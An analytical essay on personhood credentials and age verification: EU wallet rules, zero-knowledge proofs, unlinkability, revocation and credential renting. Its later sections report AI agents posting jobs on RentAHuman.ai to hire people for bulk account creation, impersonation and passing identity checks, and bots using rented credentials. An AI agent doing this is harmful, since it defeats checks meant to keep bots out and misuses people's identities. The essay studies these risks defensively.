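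Minocha and colleagues could see only what left the browser, not what Yoti's servers did with it. Yoti says it deletes the data from most methods as soon as the check ends and keeps a record of the result for up to six months. Most state laws on these checks require deletion of identifying data, but Tennessee requires "anonymized" records to be kept for at least seven years and a new check after every hour.

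The defenders argue that this is what happens without anonymous proof. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) likewise finds that document checks collect far more data than they need, exposing people to leaks and profiling. A zero-knowledge proof of "over 18" would make most of that collection unnecessary. Minocha and colleagues agree that such a proof could be better for privacy, but warn that a government could cut off a citizen's internet access by invalidating a digital ID. One possible compromise is Florida's law, which requires sites to offer an anonymous method alongside any other they use.

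Both sides can be right, because an anonymous proof would do less harm than a passport check each time a site asked for it, but sites would ask more often. Whether people end up better off depends on how many of those requests would replace passport checks and how many would be new.

### One account each, and one secret behind them

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that digital IDs could leave people with less practical pseudonymity than they have now, even if the cryptography works perfectly. ("ZK-wrapped" means that the holder proves facts from the ID in zero knowledge.) In his view, people stay pseudonymous by having several accounts, perhaps one under their own name and another for things they don't want their employer to read. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts. If a site gives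 each credential one permanent pseudonym, and each person has one credential, nobody can have a second account there.

A system can avoid this in principle. For example, World's design lets a site request a different pseudonym for each action. But Buterin expects social media companies to choose one account per person because that suits their business.

Another part of the argument about coercion is that all of a person's pseudonyms come from one secret. If a border officer makes Mara reveal hers (7 in the earlier example), he can compute her pseudonym for any site and any past month, and anyone with the sites' logs can then look up what she did. With ordinary accounts, he would have to know which ones to ask about, and she could leave one out.

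Buterin points out that the US government already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could set a similar condition. He suggests having the user and the site compute each pseudonym together, so that the user's secret alone would not be enough to compute it. This makes coercion harder, but the officer could still hand Mara her phone and tell her to log in to the forum. If the forum allows only one account per person, she can't show him a harmless one instead.

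Buterin argues that allowing everyone five accounts wouldn't solve the problem, because an officer who knew the limit would ask for all five. He wants no fixed limit on identities, but wants each extra one to cost more than the last, so that N identities cost N². At a base price of $1, five would cost $25 and 400 would cost $160,000, compared with $400 at a flat price of $1 each. He derives the square from a model of voting in which someone with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and ten times as much at stake, and so gains 100 times as much from voting.

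This price is hard to charge because the seller has to know that an identity is the buyer's fifth. The buyer could prove the number in zero knowledge, using a counter like the one for the forum's three daily posts, but then one secret would again link all five identities.

Buterin proposes many kinds of ID, including government documents, company accounts and vouching by friends, with none of them held by nearly everyone. Most people have some of these, each additional one takes more effort to get, and an officer demanding someone's IDs can't know how many to ask for. Adler and colleagues also favor several issuers, but they want to limit the total. Buterin thinks few uses need a strict limit of one per person, but a binding vote is still the hard case.

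He also accepts much of the defenders' reply. He says a site grossly violates good security practice if it learns someone's legal identity when it only needs to know that they aren't a bot. Sites that want to limit accounts but have no anonymous way to do so can ask for a phone number, which is already tied to a name and often leaks. A defender can add that the visa rule applies to ordinary accounts, so avoiding personhood credentials doesn't prevent coercion.

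The argument applies most strongly to a credential that nearly everyone has and that sites use to count people permanently. It applies less to the Clear Human Web's tokens and PACT's Credentials, which don't give each person one lasting pseudonym per site, so people could still open several accounts.

### Rules that can change after launch

The third argument concerns the people in charge:

1. Cryptography limits what a given proof reveals, but rules decide what the credential contains, what a site may ask for and which kinds of proof a wallet must support.
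2. Whoever writes those rules can rewrite them, sometimes with less scrutiny than the original promises received.
3. By then, people and sites may depend on the system too much to leave it.
4. The safeguards at launch are therefore not a good enough reason to make the system a condition of using the internet.

World's decision to end its erasure option is a small example. The EU wallet is a better test because its safeguards are in a law. The European Parliament helped write that law, but the Commission sets the details through implementing acts. National governments vote on those acts, but Parliament does not.

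In February 2026, less than two years after the law was passed, the Commission published drafts that would change those details. On March 10, EDRi and nine other groups objected that the drafts weakened protection against tracking, left a safeguard against excessive requests optional, made a facial image mandatory and interpreted the right to a pseudonym narrowly. Epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, provided much of the legal analysis. The Commission adopted the final acts on July 15, so readers can check the outcome of each objection.

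A registration certificate lists the data that a relying party has registered to request, so the wallet can warn the user if the site asks for more. The 2025 rules, as published on EUR-Lex, said only that member states "may" require such certificates, and the drafts kept them optional. epicenter.works' *Open letter concerning the fourth batch of eIDAS Implementing Acts* (2026) gives the example of an age-check company that sets up in a country without certificates and quietly asks selected users for their legal identity. A single lax country would therefore weaken the protection everywhere. The Commission had given way on this point after protests in late 2024 but changed its mind within weeks, according to heise online's *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet*.

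The European Commission (2026) replied that registrars could suspend a site that asked for too much. The groups objected in epicenter.works' *Rejoinder* (2026) that "may suspend" doesn't oblige registrars to act. The groups won this dispute. The final act on registration, the European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1730* (2026, in Polish), requires every state to ensure that registered parties get certificates automatically and that wallets tell users when a request goes beyond the certificate.

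However, wallets don't have to check the certificates until August 11, 2028, more than 19 months after the deadline for launching the wallets. The warning also appears only when a site requests something it didn't register to ask for, so a forum that registered to ask for names could ask for one without triggering it.

The drafts would have required every PID to contain a portrait. According to the *Rejoinder*, Parliament had wanted the law to say that biometrics should not be obligatory, and dropped this only after assurances that they would not be an inherent part of the wallet. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet biometric compromise draws privacy concerns* reports that the Commission wanted portraits so that wallets would work with mobile driver's licenses abroad and could be used for face-to-face checks. Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Estonia and other countries opposed the requirement,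 and the Commission withdrew the drafts from a vote, according to Euractiv's *Capitals at odds with Brussels* (2026).

The June 18 compromise became part of the final act on wallets, published in Spanish as the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1731 de la Comisión* (2026). The portrait becomes part of the mandatory data in August 2028, but each state may let its users refuse to include one. Before sending the portrait, a wallet must warn the user that the request involves biometric data and get explicit confirmation.

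The groups' open letter overstated the danger in one respect. It said that anyone who used the wallet to identify themselves would have to hand over their portrait, but users can withhold it like any other attribute. The Commission also says sites can't request it for a simple age check. But Thomas Lohninger, who runs epicenter.works, told Biometric Update that consent often isn't real when an employer or public authority is asking.

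The groups wanted each relying party to state whether it had a legal duty to identify its users, so that the wallet could offer a pseudonym if there was no such duty. The Commission replied that the right to a pseudonym applies directly. One of its drafts did add an article on how relying parties must accept pseudonyms. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) welcomed that article in its *Formal comments on the draft Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2026). The final act on registration leaves the article out, and the final act on wallets deletes a paragraph from the existing rules on pseudonyms.

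The right therefore remains, but with less detail about how to exercise it. The *Rejoinder* warned that without technical specifications for pseudonyms, it might be impossible to certify any wallet. The lack of specifications would also affect the Clear Human Web, whose token issuer uses a wallet pseudonym to count refills.

The groups complained that the drafts weakened the law's ban on tracking by requiring wallets only to "enable" privacy techniques and methods for revoking credentials only to "hinder" tracking. The law also uses "enable" in its separate rule on unlinkability, which weakens the first complaint. But a wallet could still comply with a privacy technique that works badly. The groups asked for a duty to make it technically impossible to link a user's transactions, but the articles of the two July acts don't include one. In September, Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026)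 reported that digital rights groups still thought the safeguards weren't ready.

The episode confirms that the Commission can try to loosen important safeguards without a vote in Parliament, even before most of the wallets exist. But safeguards can also get stronger. The final rule on certificates is stricter than the 2025 version because campaigners and national governments resisted. Once hundreds of millions of people rely on the wallet, resistance may be harder, or it may be easier because more people will notice a change.

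Defenders can also say that this dispute took place in the open, with published drafts and a vote by national governments. A private age-check company can change its policy on its own, and Minocha and colleagues found Yoti's statements about how long it keeps data hard to follow. Zero-knowledge proofs would add further protection, though today's wallets don't yet provide them. If a site received only such a proof in 2027, a new rule in 2029 couldn't turn it into a name. But the rule could let the site demand a name at the next visit, and a user who refused might lose the account.

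## Whether unlinkability survives real wallets and phones

Both sides mostly accept that it is mathematically possible for a holder to prove a fact without letting websites link her visits, even if they work with the issuer. They disagree about whether people will get that protection from a government-certified wallet on an ordinary phone. The EU wallet is a good test because the law requires unlinkability and the designs are public. The current design can stop websites from linking a person's visits on their own, but it can't stop them from doing so with the issuer's help. Zero-knowledge proofs would fix this. The Commission has published specifications and optional code for them, but its reference app doesn't enable them.

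### What the standard formats reveal

The wallet uses two credential formats, the ISO mdoc and the SD-JWT, which stores similar contents as text that web software can easily read. In both, the issuer combines each attribute with a random number called a salt, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. A PID in either format can therefore link Mara's visits through the hashes, the signature and the phone's public key, just as her driver's license did.

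According to the EDPS's *Digital identity wallets* (2025), an implementing regulation makes the ISO standards behind the mdoc the reference for showing attributes to relying parties, even though those standards don't meet the unlinkability requirements. Moro writes in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that organizations use fixed identifiers for audits and automatic fraud detection, so many of them would lose something if the identifiers disappeared.

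In June 2024 Carsten Baum, Jaap-Henk Hoepman and other cryptographers sent the Commission their *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*. The ARF (Architecture and Reference Framework) is the wallet's technical blueprint. They wrote that it relied on cryptographic methods "never designed for such requirements". They saw no way to make the design meet all the law's privacy requirements, and called for a larger redesign. That November, in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, Hoepman (2024) recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS, but acknowledged that their algorithms lacked state approval and that phones' secure hardware didn't support them.

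The blueprint now reflects the cryptographers' main point. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as the "only viable mitigation" for tracing by the issuer, in a passage that Frigo and colleagues quote.

### Single-use copies

For now, the wallet uses batch issuance to address linkability. Suppose Mara's wallet receives 30 single-use copies of her PID, each with its own salts, signature and phone key. The news site and the forum each get a different copy, so they have no shared number to match.

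This protection would require a country with 10 million wallets to sign 300 million credentials each time it issued every wallet a batch of 30. In slides hosted by HPI, the German institute where Lehmann works, she and Bormann point out that wallets also need batches of other signed statements, including those they show to issuers. A wallet that runs out of copies has to fetch more or reuse one, and reuse makes two visits linkable again. Hoepman asked in 2024 whether batches would be mandatory. In October 2026 Porcelli still described batch issuance of the PID as under discussion.

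Batches don't protect Mara if the issuer colludes with the sites, because the issuer can still recognize every copy it signed. The law forbids such tracking, and it would be hard to hide, because the issuer would have to store every signature and the sites would have to keep sending it the ones they receive. In *EU Digital Identity*, epicenter.works complains that the Commission repeatedly answered privacy objections by pointing to such legal duties, and argues that abstract rights are no remedy when the technology itself creates the risk.

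*Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) strengthens that reply by showing that an issuer could trace people without keeping a large database or exchanging messages with sites at every visit. The issuer would depart slightly from the rules when creating credentials, in a way the holder couldn't detect. Any site with a short secret key could then work out whose credential it had received.

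Salts are supposed to be random, but Mara's wallet can't check how the issuer chose them. Suppose, for simplicity, that a salt has four digits and the issuer knows Mara as number 7. The issuer picks the first two digits at random, say 41. It scrambles 41 with the secret key to get 62, then adds 7 to get the last two digits, so the salt is 4169. In her next copy, the first two digits are 15, which the key scrambles to 88, so the salt is 1595. The two salts look unrelated to Mara. But a site receives the salt of any attribute she discloses, and if it has the key, it can recompute 62 and 88, subtract them from 69 and 95, and get 7 both times.

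A legal ban works poorly against tracing that nobody can notice. Burmeister and colleagues also propose lightweight changes that provably counter these attacks. To trace people, a dishonest issuer would have to go back to keeping records and comparing them with the sites' records, which investigators are more likely to discover. That kind of tracing would still be possible because the issuer would still see every signature it made.

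### A chip that makes only one kind of signature

According to the EDPS, the Commission reportedly did not adopt zero-knowledge proofs because the technology was immature, lacked standards, and was poorly suited to current phones, which will be the slowest of these obstacles to change.

The difficulty comes from device binding. A thief could copy a credential that was only a file, so the issuer includes a public key in it and the phone keeps the matching private key in a secure chip. At each visit the chip signs a fresh random number from the site. Chips in today's phones can do this only with ECDSA, on a curve that BBS can't use. The EDPS says that manufacturers would have to change both the chips and the operating-system functions around them, and that they can't do this soon, particularly for cheaper phones.

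Lehmann shows that the chip can sign the site's random number with ECDSA as usual and leave the zero-knowledge proof to the phone's main processor, as Longfellow does. If issuers switched to BBS while phones kept their ECDSA chips, the phone would need a more complicated proof only for the chip's signature. The site knows the random number, so the phone doesn't have to prove anything about hashing it. The phone can also reveal part of the signature, because the chip makes a new one each time. The proof for the chip's signature works the same way at every visit, so developers could write the code for it once and use BBS for the part that changes, such as which attributes Mara discloses.

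Today's chips therefore make anonymous credentials slower and more complicated, but they don't rule them out.

### Approval at the highest level

Lehmann says the zero-knowledge proof would also have to be standardized and certified for the EU's highest assurance level, even though it runs outside the chip. The wallet has to meet that level, and for regulated uses such as national identity, its cryptography has to be on a list of agreed mechanisms from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

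Moro gives several reasons why this takes so long. Certification bodies expect cryptography they know how to assess. The organizations that run the system would pay for the engineering, audits and certification, but users would get most of the benefit. Those organizations also rely on records that show who was at fault after a fraud, and anti-money-laundering rules require some of them to identify their customers. Public bodies tend to prefer small changes to systems they already know.

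Moro concludes that neither industry obstruction nor indifference to privacy can fully explain the choice of linkable formats, but epicenter.works calls industry pressure a key reason. Moro's analysis draws on technical documents and earlier research, not interviews, so it can't show how much pressure companies applied. It does explain why these old formats could survive even without lobbying.

Not every credential needs the highest level. Lehmann gives proof of age as an exception, which helps explain why the first EU test of zero-knowledge proofs is an age check.

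### Cancelling a credential without exposing its holder

If someone steals Mara's phone, the issuer has to cancel her PID, and websites need to know it is no longer valid. One common method is a public status list. Her credential contains its position in the list, and a site checks that entry to see whether the credential is still valid. But sites can also recognize her by that position, because it is another unique number. If a site instead asks the issuer about her credential directly, the issuer learns which site she is visiting.

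Batches make this harder. Each of Mara's 30 copies needs its own position in the list. If the issuer cancels all 30 at once, someone who compares the list before and after may be able to tell that the copies belonged to the same person.

The EDPS reports that some researchers favor very short validity periods. If Mara's PID lasts only a week and is stolen, the issuer can refuse to renew it, though the thief may be able to use it until it expires. An expiry time exact to the second can also be used to track her, because few other people will share it. The EU Age Verification Solution's *ANNEX B*, part of the specification for the EU's age-check app, warns about this kind of tracking. An issuer could make all credentials issued on the same day expire at the same midnight, or the phone could prove in zero knowledge that the credential hasn't expired.

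An accumulator, a single number that represents all the valid credentials, allows faster cancellation. Suppose the modulus is 3233, as in the blind-signature example, and the only valid credentials are Mara's, numbered 7, and another numbered 11. The issuer raises 2 to the power 7 × 11, divides by 3233, and publishes the remainder, 715. It gives Mara's wallet 2048, which is 2¹¹. Raising 2048 to the 7th power and dividing by 3233 also leaves 715, so her number must be part of the published value. Her phone can prove this in zero knowledge, without revealing 7 or 2048.

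To cancel Mara's credential, the issuer publishes 2048 in place of 715, which removes the 7. If the numbers were large, her phone could no longer find a value whose 7th power matches the published one. The other wallet's number also has to change, from 128 to 2. In a real system, every remaining wallet would need an update after each cancellation.

Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues were still comparing the available revocation methods in August 2026, in *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*. The EDPS says researchers consider revocation a hard problem, and that efficient solutions often require compromises.

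### Choosing something that quantum computers won't break

Issuers also have to consider that a quantum computer could forge both ECDSA and BBS signatures. The EDPS warns that a system designed around one algorithm is hard to change. It also says researchers are still looking for efficient ways to build quantum-safe anonymous credentials.

Moro recommends adding quantum-resistant zero-knowledge proofs on top of the existing formats. If issuers later moved from ECDSA to a quantum-safe signature, developers would have to write a new circuit, but wallets and sites could keep using the same kind of proof.

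Phone makers will have to replace ECDSA in their chips as well. This weakens the case for building BBS's curves into the next generation, since manufacturers might soon have to replace those too. It also strengthens the case for Longfellow as a first step.

### Specifications without a working wallet

The Commission has specifications for both approaches. The January 2026 version of TS13 covers proofs over existing signatures. It allows any suitable proof system but defines only one, Longfellow. TS14, from February, covers BBS and similar signatures.

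Developers of national wallets can start from the Commission's reference code. According to Porcelli, the code's core library has offered Longfellow as an option since January, but the documentation describes using it in person, such as showing a phone to a bartender, and not on websites. The reference app doesn't enable the proofs. Porcelli checked the app's release notes up to October 2.

Neither specification covers pseudonyms. A wallet that implemented TS13 could prove to a poll that Mara was over 18, and even the issuer couldn't help trace her. But the poll couldn't tell if she voted twice. The Commission has discussed limiting each person to a set number of pseudonyms to defend against troll farms. In a September 2026 paper, it kept this as a requirement and considered it necessary in the long run. The current design can't enforce such a limit because it builds on WebAuthn, the standard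 behind passkeys.

*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) outlines a protocol for wallet pseudonyms and two ways to build it from well-studied parts. Lehmann prefers BBS and shelat helped design Longfellow, so researchers from both camps have worked on the missing pseudonym protocol.

In 2025 the EDPS advised building in full privacy protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet. Failing that, it wanted a design that could adopt anonymous credentials as soon as possible. The Commission has in effect taken the second course. Moro's analysis suggests this is risky, because every issuer and website that builds software for the linkable formats makes a later change more expensive. Longfellow reduces the risk because issuers don't have to change anything, but websites would still need software to check the new proofs.

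### The age-verification app

The EU's age-verification app comes closest to a deployment. It follows the same specifications as the wallet, and in April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year. Pilot countries include France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Spain.

An attestation provider (the issuer) checks the user's age once and sends the app a batch of signed proofs. According to the EU Age Verification Solution's *Threat Model*, each proof states only that "this person is over 18". The app presents one of them when a website requests proof of age. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* says that a batch contains 30 proofs and that users have to scan their passports again when they run out.

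A pornography site that uses the app learns far less than one that asks for a driver's license. But Porcelli points out that the provider has seen every proof it issued. If the site and the provider compare records, they can match a plain proof to the person who received it. The covert attacks on batches also apply here.

The Commission's specification compares five zero-knowledge schemes that could prevent this. All three versions of BBS fail its requirement to minimize disruption to existing systems. Longfellow and Microsoft's Crescent receive the same ratings, but the specification favors Longfellow because it fits existing credentials and how providers issue them. But it calls the feature experimental and says the scheme "has not been peer-reviewed", although the paper on Longfellow appeared in a cryptography journal in May 2026.

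Yivi examined the code and found that only a demonstration version of the app could produce zero-knowledge proofs. The official software for websites couldn't check them, so nobody could benefit from them yet. In August 2026, the EU Age Verification Solution made these proofs the mandatory way to present an age, with plain mdocs as a fallback.

The fallback could undo much of the benefit, because the app may send a proof that the provider can recognize if a website's software doesn't support zero-knowledge proofs. A site that wanted to trace its visitors could claim not to support zero-knowledge proofs. The project's website says that visits to different services "cannot be correlated" through the app. This is true when sites only compare records with each other, if each plain proof is used only once, but sites working with the provider could still correlate visits unless the app uses zero-knowledge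 proofs.

### Yivi's criticism of the passport check

Yivi offers a rival wallet, so it has an interest in finding fault with the EU app, and its main objection is about security. The app uses the phone to read the passport and compare the user's face with the passport photo, then reports a birth date to the provider. The provider has no independent evidence that these checks took place, so someone who tampers with the process could get a valid proof of age without a suitable passport.

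The app works this way to protect privacy, since the face and most of the passport data never leave the phone. Yivi argues that the specification contradicts itself by requiring the provider to verify the user's age reliably while giving it no personal information. Yivi would instead have the phone send the provider the passport data that the issuing state signed. The provider could check that signature, but would also see the holder's name, nationality and document number. Yivi recommends that the provider delete these immediately, but users would have to trust it to do so.

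The Commission has come closest to an answer in another part of the August revision, which has the provider verify the app's integrity before issuing proofs. This should make modified apps harder to use. Yivi had argued before the revision that such a check shows only that the app is genuine, not that it scanned a passport or that the birth date is correct. It also warned that using Google's version would shut out people whose Android phones run without Google's services. Whether the new check is enough depends on whether it also protects the result the app reports.

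Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle ease this conflict too. A phone could prove, without revealing the holder's name, that a state signed the passport and that the holder is over 18. The provider would then have evidence of age, but it would still need a way to check that the passport belonged to the person holding the phone. Improving the proof sent to the website wouldn't solve this, because that proof would hide a fraudulently obtained credential just as well as an honestly obtained one.

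### A wallet that already uses anonymous credentials

Yivi's wallet, formerly called IRMA, shows that people can use anonymous credentials in daily life. It has used IBM's Idemix system since its first releases. Yivi says people use the wallet every day in Dutch healthcare, government and education. A user can prove that she is over 18 without giving her birth date, and sites can't link her presentations to each other.

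When a user adds a passport, Yivi's server checks the state's signature and tests whether the passport's chip is really present. The company says that it has offered this since 2025 and that an outside security firm found no major problems. Yivi therefore sees more than the EU's provider at enrollment, but its anonymous credentials reveal less afterward.

This weakens the claim that the technology is too immature to use. But phone chips and the approved list of algorithms would still be obstacles to replacing the EU wallet's formats with Idemix at the highest assurance level. Even Yivi now offers SD-JWT alongside Idemix, which suggests that the rest of the market strongly favors the linkable format.

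### Clues outside the credential

Even a perfect proof doesn't hide Mara's network address, which can link her visits. Porcelli adds that her internet provider can see when her device contacts a token issuer and infer that she probably holds proofs, though it can't read them. If she uses Tor, the provider can still see that she is using it.

Timing can also link a wallet's request for a new batch of credentials to a site visit soon afterward, as with Privacy Pass tokens, unless the wallet fetches batches well in advance. Reusable zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need for renewals. But the simplest way to cancel credentials is to give them short validity periods, which makes renewals more frequent and creates more timing clues.

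If each country has its own issuer, the key that a site uses to check a proof also reveals the holder's country, which often indicates her nationality. A key from Malta narrows the possibilities from about 450 million people in the EU to a little over half a million, and a small Danish forum might have only one user from Malta.

The wallet could instead prove that one of a list of accepted issuers signed the credential, as PACT does for its Anchors. In 2026, Jonathan Katz and Marek Sefranek published a way to do this with BBS. TS13 leaves this feature out of scope, so a proof that follows TS13 can hide Mara's name, signature and phone key but still reveal her country.

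## Whether a credential stays with the person it was issued to

Suppose Mara enrolls with an honest issuer in March and, in April, lets a stranger's bot use her credential for $10. When the bot posts on the forum, the forum receives a valid proof. The proof shows that an issuer once checked a person and gave her a credential, but not that she is the one posting now.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems can't get credentials of their own, but a bot with a rented one doesn't need to.

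### Why a sale is hard to detect

A bartender can compare the photo on a driver's license with the customer's face, but an anonymous credential includes nothing that a site could compare with the person using it. For this reason, *LinkDID* (2023), a paper proposing an identity scheme, describes anonymity and non-transferability as fundamentally in conflict. If each proof named the credential's rightful owner, a site could check that she was the one using it, but it could also track her.

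Sites often notice when an ordinary account changes hands because the login country or writing style suddenly changes. To notice this, they must compare visits, which unlinkability prevents. A per-site pseudonym allows comparison only within one site and one epoch.

Mara could sell her private key, or keep it and answer challenges for a buyer. Device binding prevents her from selling the key, but her phone could still sign whatever the buyer forwards to it. She could also lend someone the phone, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out. *zk-X509* (2026), a scheme for using existing identity certificates on blockchains, states that no cryptographic mechanism can stop a willing user from letting others use a credential. It calls preventing this without losing privacy an open problem.

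*zk-X509* instead relies on the law to deter sharing. In South Korea, sharing the private key of a national certificate is a crime. The threat of prosecution is strongest when police can trace a misused certificate to its owner. With an anonymous credential, they would need other evidence, such as a record of payment for the key.

Lending a credential is often legitimate. Suppose Mara gives ten of her tokens to her own agent, which reads ten news sites for her, and sells ten more to a stranger whose bot copies articles from the same sites. The sites receive 20 equally valid tokens. The two cases differ in whose instructions the program follows, which the tokens don't show. Porcelli accepts that his design can't distinguish a rented token from a delegated one. A signed delegation wouldn't distinguish them either, because Mara could sign one for the stranger's bot.

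### Idena's hired humans

The best evidence on renting credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain that aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, though the findings are unfavorable to the project.

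Idena verified people without documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same time and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle was a set of photos that formed a story in one order and made no sense in another. An account gained full "human" status after four sessions. Since everyone took the test at once, one person could maintain only one account, or two or three in rare cases. Bots failed to create accounts during the period, which ended before today's AI models existed.

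Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings inside the account, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account's verified status. A seller who still had the private key could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked earnings, leaving the buyer with an unverified account. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that this risk undermined trading in accounts.

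It did not stop operators from hiring people to keep accounts going. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to attend the sessions or find others to attend. An Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used altered software that hid the private key from them, so they solved the puzzles for accounts they had never controlled. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers.

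The work was profitable because the rewards far exceeded local wages. The median reward was $14 for a session of about 15 minutes. At the median wages the paper cites, 15 minutes of work cost about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia. An operator who paid those wages could keep more than $13 per account, though nobody knows what most operators paid.

Idena put notices on the puzzles to alert participants, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it began letting accounts join pools openly if they gave up their individual votes. This made the pools visible but also cheaper to run, because an operator no longer needed separate software for every account. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

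Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and found signs in all of them that somebody other than the participants had the private keys. For example, many accounts made transactions at the same moment or sent all their earnings to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the researchers grouped the 31 pools into 23 entities. In May 2022, these entities made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

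An operator who controlled people's keys wasn't necessarily exploiting them. Some participants may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid the trouble of running an account, and the blockchain doesn't record what people agreed to elsewhere. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most participants made no such arrangement, because they found almost no advertising for such a service and almost no complaints from customers. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Idena also paid people to have accounts, which gave operators an income. A credential for reading the news would provide no such income, so the money would have to come from whoever wanted to misuse the credential.

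The large pools had 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes, because Idena gave each pool one vote. It could apply that rule only to pools it could see. The researchers could count the puppeteers because Idena publishes every transfer between accounts. If the accounts had used unlinkable pseudonyms, the same pools could have formed and no one could have measured them.

### What a borrowed human costs

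World checks the iris at enrollment, but an ordinary login needs only the private key on the user's phone. People were selling access before the project launched its currency. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (May 2023) reported that buyers could get credentials for as little as $30. A Chinese outlet had reported that the sellers were trading iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and other countries. According to Gizmodo, World replied that people were sending verified World IDs, not iris scans, to other people's apps. The project acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures.

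Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a later screenshot, shared by the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT, of verified accounts on sale for as little as 50 cents. The screenshot is weak evidence because it doesn't show that the accounts worked or that anyone bought them. Neither report estimates how many accounts changed hands, so the share of World IDs controlled by someone other than the person they were issued to is unknown.

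AI agents can now look for such sellers themselves. RentAHuman.ai, which opened in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job listings publicly visible there on February 20. Programs had posted 99 of them (32.7%), either with an API key or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. That doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can use either channel. But the share of automated listings could be higher, since a program that controls a browser looks like a person. The most active account using the Model Context Protocol posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

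Both researchers independently judged which listings were relevant to security, then sorted those into six kinds of abuse:

- creating accounts in bulk, such as Gmail accounts at $12 to $15 each, with places for up to 100 workers
- posing as someone else, including in job interviews, for $60 an hour
- gathering information, for example by phoning an organization or photographing a place
- following and commenting on social media, at $1 a time for as many as 500 workers
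- helping with one-time login codes, for $60
- signing up to cryptocurrency exchanges through referral links, for $3 to $5

The last job is the closest to renting out a personhood credential, because the worker has to pass an identity check for someone else's benefit. In the study's detailed figures, $25 per worker is the median price for nearly all the listings, including harmless ones, though the abstract gives it as the median price of abuse. Four of the six kinds of abuse had medians of $13 or less.

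The study documents what buyers asked for but doesn't establish what they received. The listings drew a median of 29 applications each, but workers had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the 12,049 advertised places, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. One researcher followed an Instagram page as a job required and was never paid. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with only one mistake, so the platform could have blocked much of this activity, at least until posters learned to reword their listings.

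The market was still active in the spring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the listings from accounts labeled as agents or bots, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55% of those from accounts labeled as human. AI systems still can't go to the DMV in person, as South remarked, but an agent can advertise for a person to go.

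### How many identities a person can rent out

A limit on credentials can't prevent renting, but it does restrict how much each person has to rent. Porcelli derives the limit for his tokens. Suppose a site accepts several issuers, and issuer 1 gives each person at most k₁ tokens per epoch, issuer 2 at most k₂, and so on. The site accepts each token once and treats each accepted token as one visitor. The number of visitors that one person can be on that site in one epoch, N, is therefore limited:

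N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

If the forum accepts one issuer with k = 1 and another with k = 3, Mara's tokens can account for at most four visitors there, whether she uses them herself, gives them to her agent, rents them out or loses them to a thief. If the total is 1, she gives up her own place by renting it out, which matters to her only if she uses the forum.

The bound holds on two conditions. Every accepted issuer must honestly check people and count their tokens. Each person must also have only one pseudonym at each issuer, because the issuer counts tokens per pseudonym.

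Today's EU wallet fails the second condition because a user can replace her pseudonym at the issuer, as Alice could. She can also hold several pseudonyms at once, and nothing ties a pseudonym to the PID that the wallet presents with it. One device can contain several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms. Counting PIDs instead would stop working once wallets used a fresh copy for every presentation.

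If k is 1 and approving the requests for each new pseudonym takes 30 seconds, one person could collect 10,000 tokens in about 83 hours without renting anything. That fits within a monthly epoch.

### The price of 10,000 identities

Now suppose that both conditions hold and an attacker wants 10,000 identities at one site for one epoch. Suppose also that each person charges $10 for everything they can supply there, which is between the lowest prices and the $30 reported for World credentials in 2023. The last column uses 50 cents instead, about what 15 minutes' work pays at the Russian median wage.

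| What the site accepts | Identities per person | People needed | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer, k = 1 | 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| One issuer, k = 10 | 10 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Five issuers, k = 1 each | Up to 5 | At least 2,000 | At least $20,000 | At least $1,000 |

The five-issuer figures apply only if every seller has enrolled with all five. If sellers had enrolled with only two on average, the attacker would need 5,000 sellers, which would cost $50,000 at $10 each.

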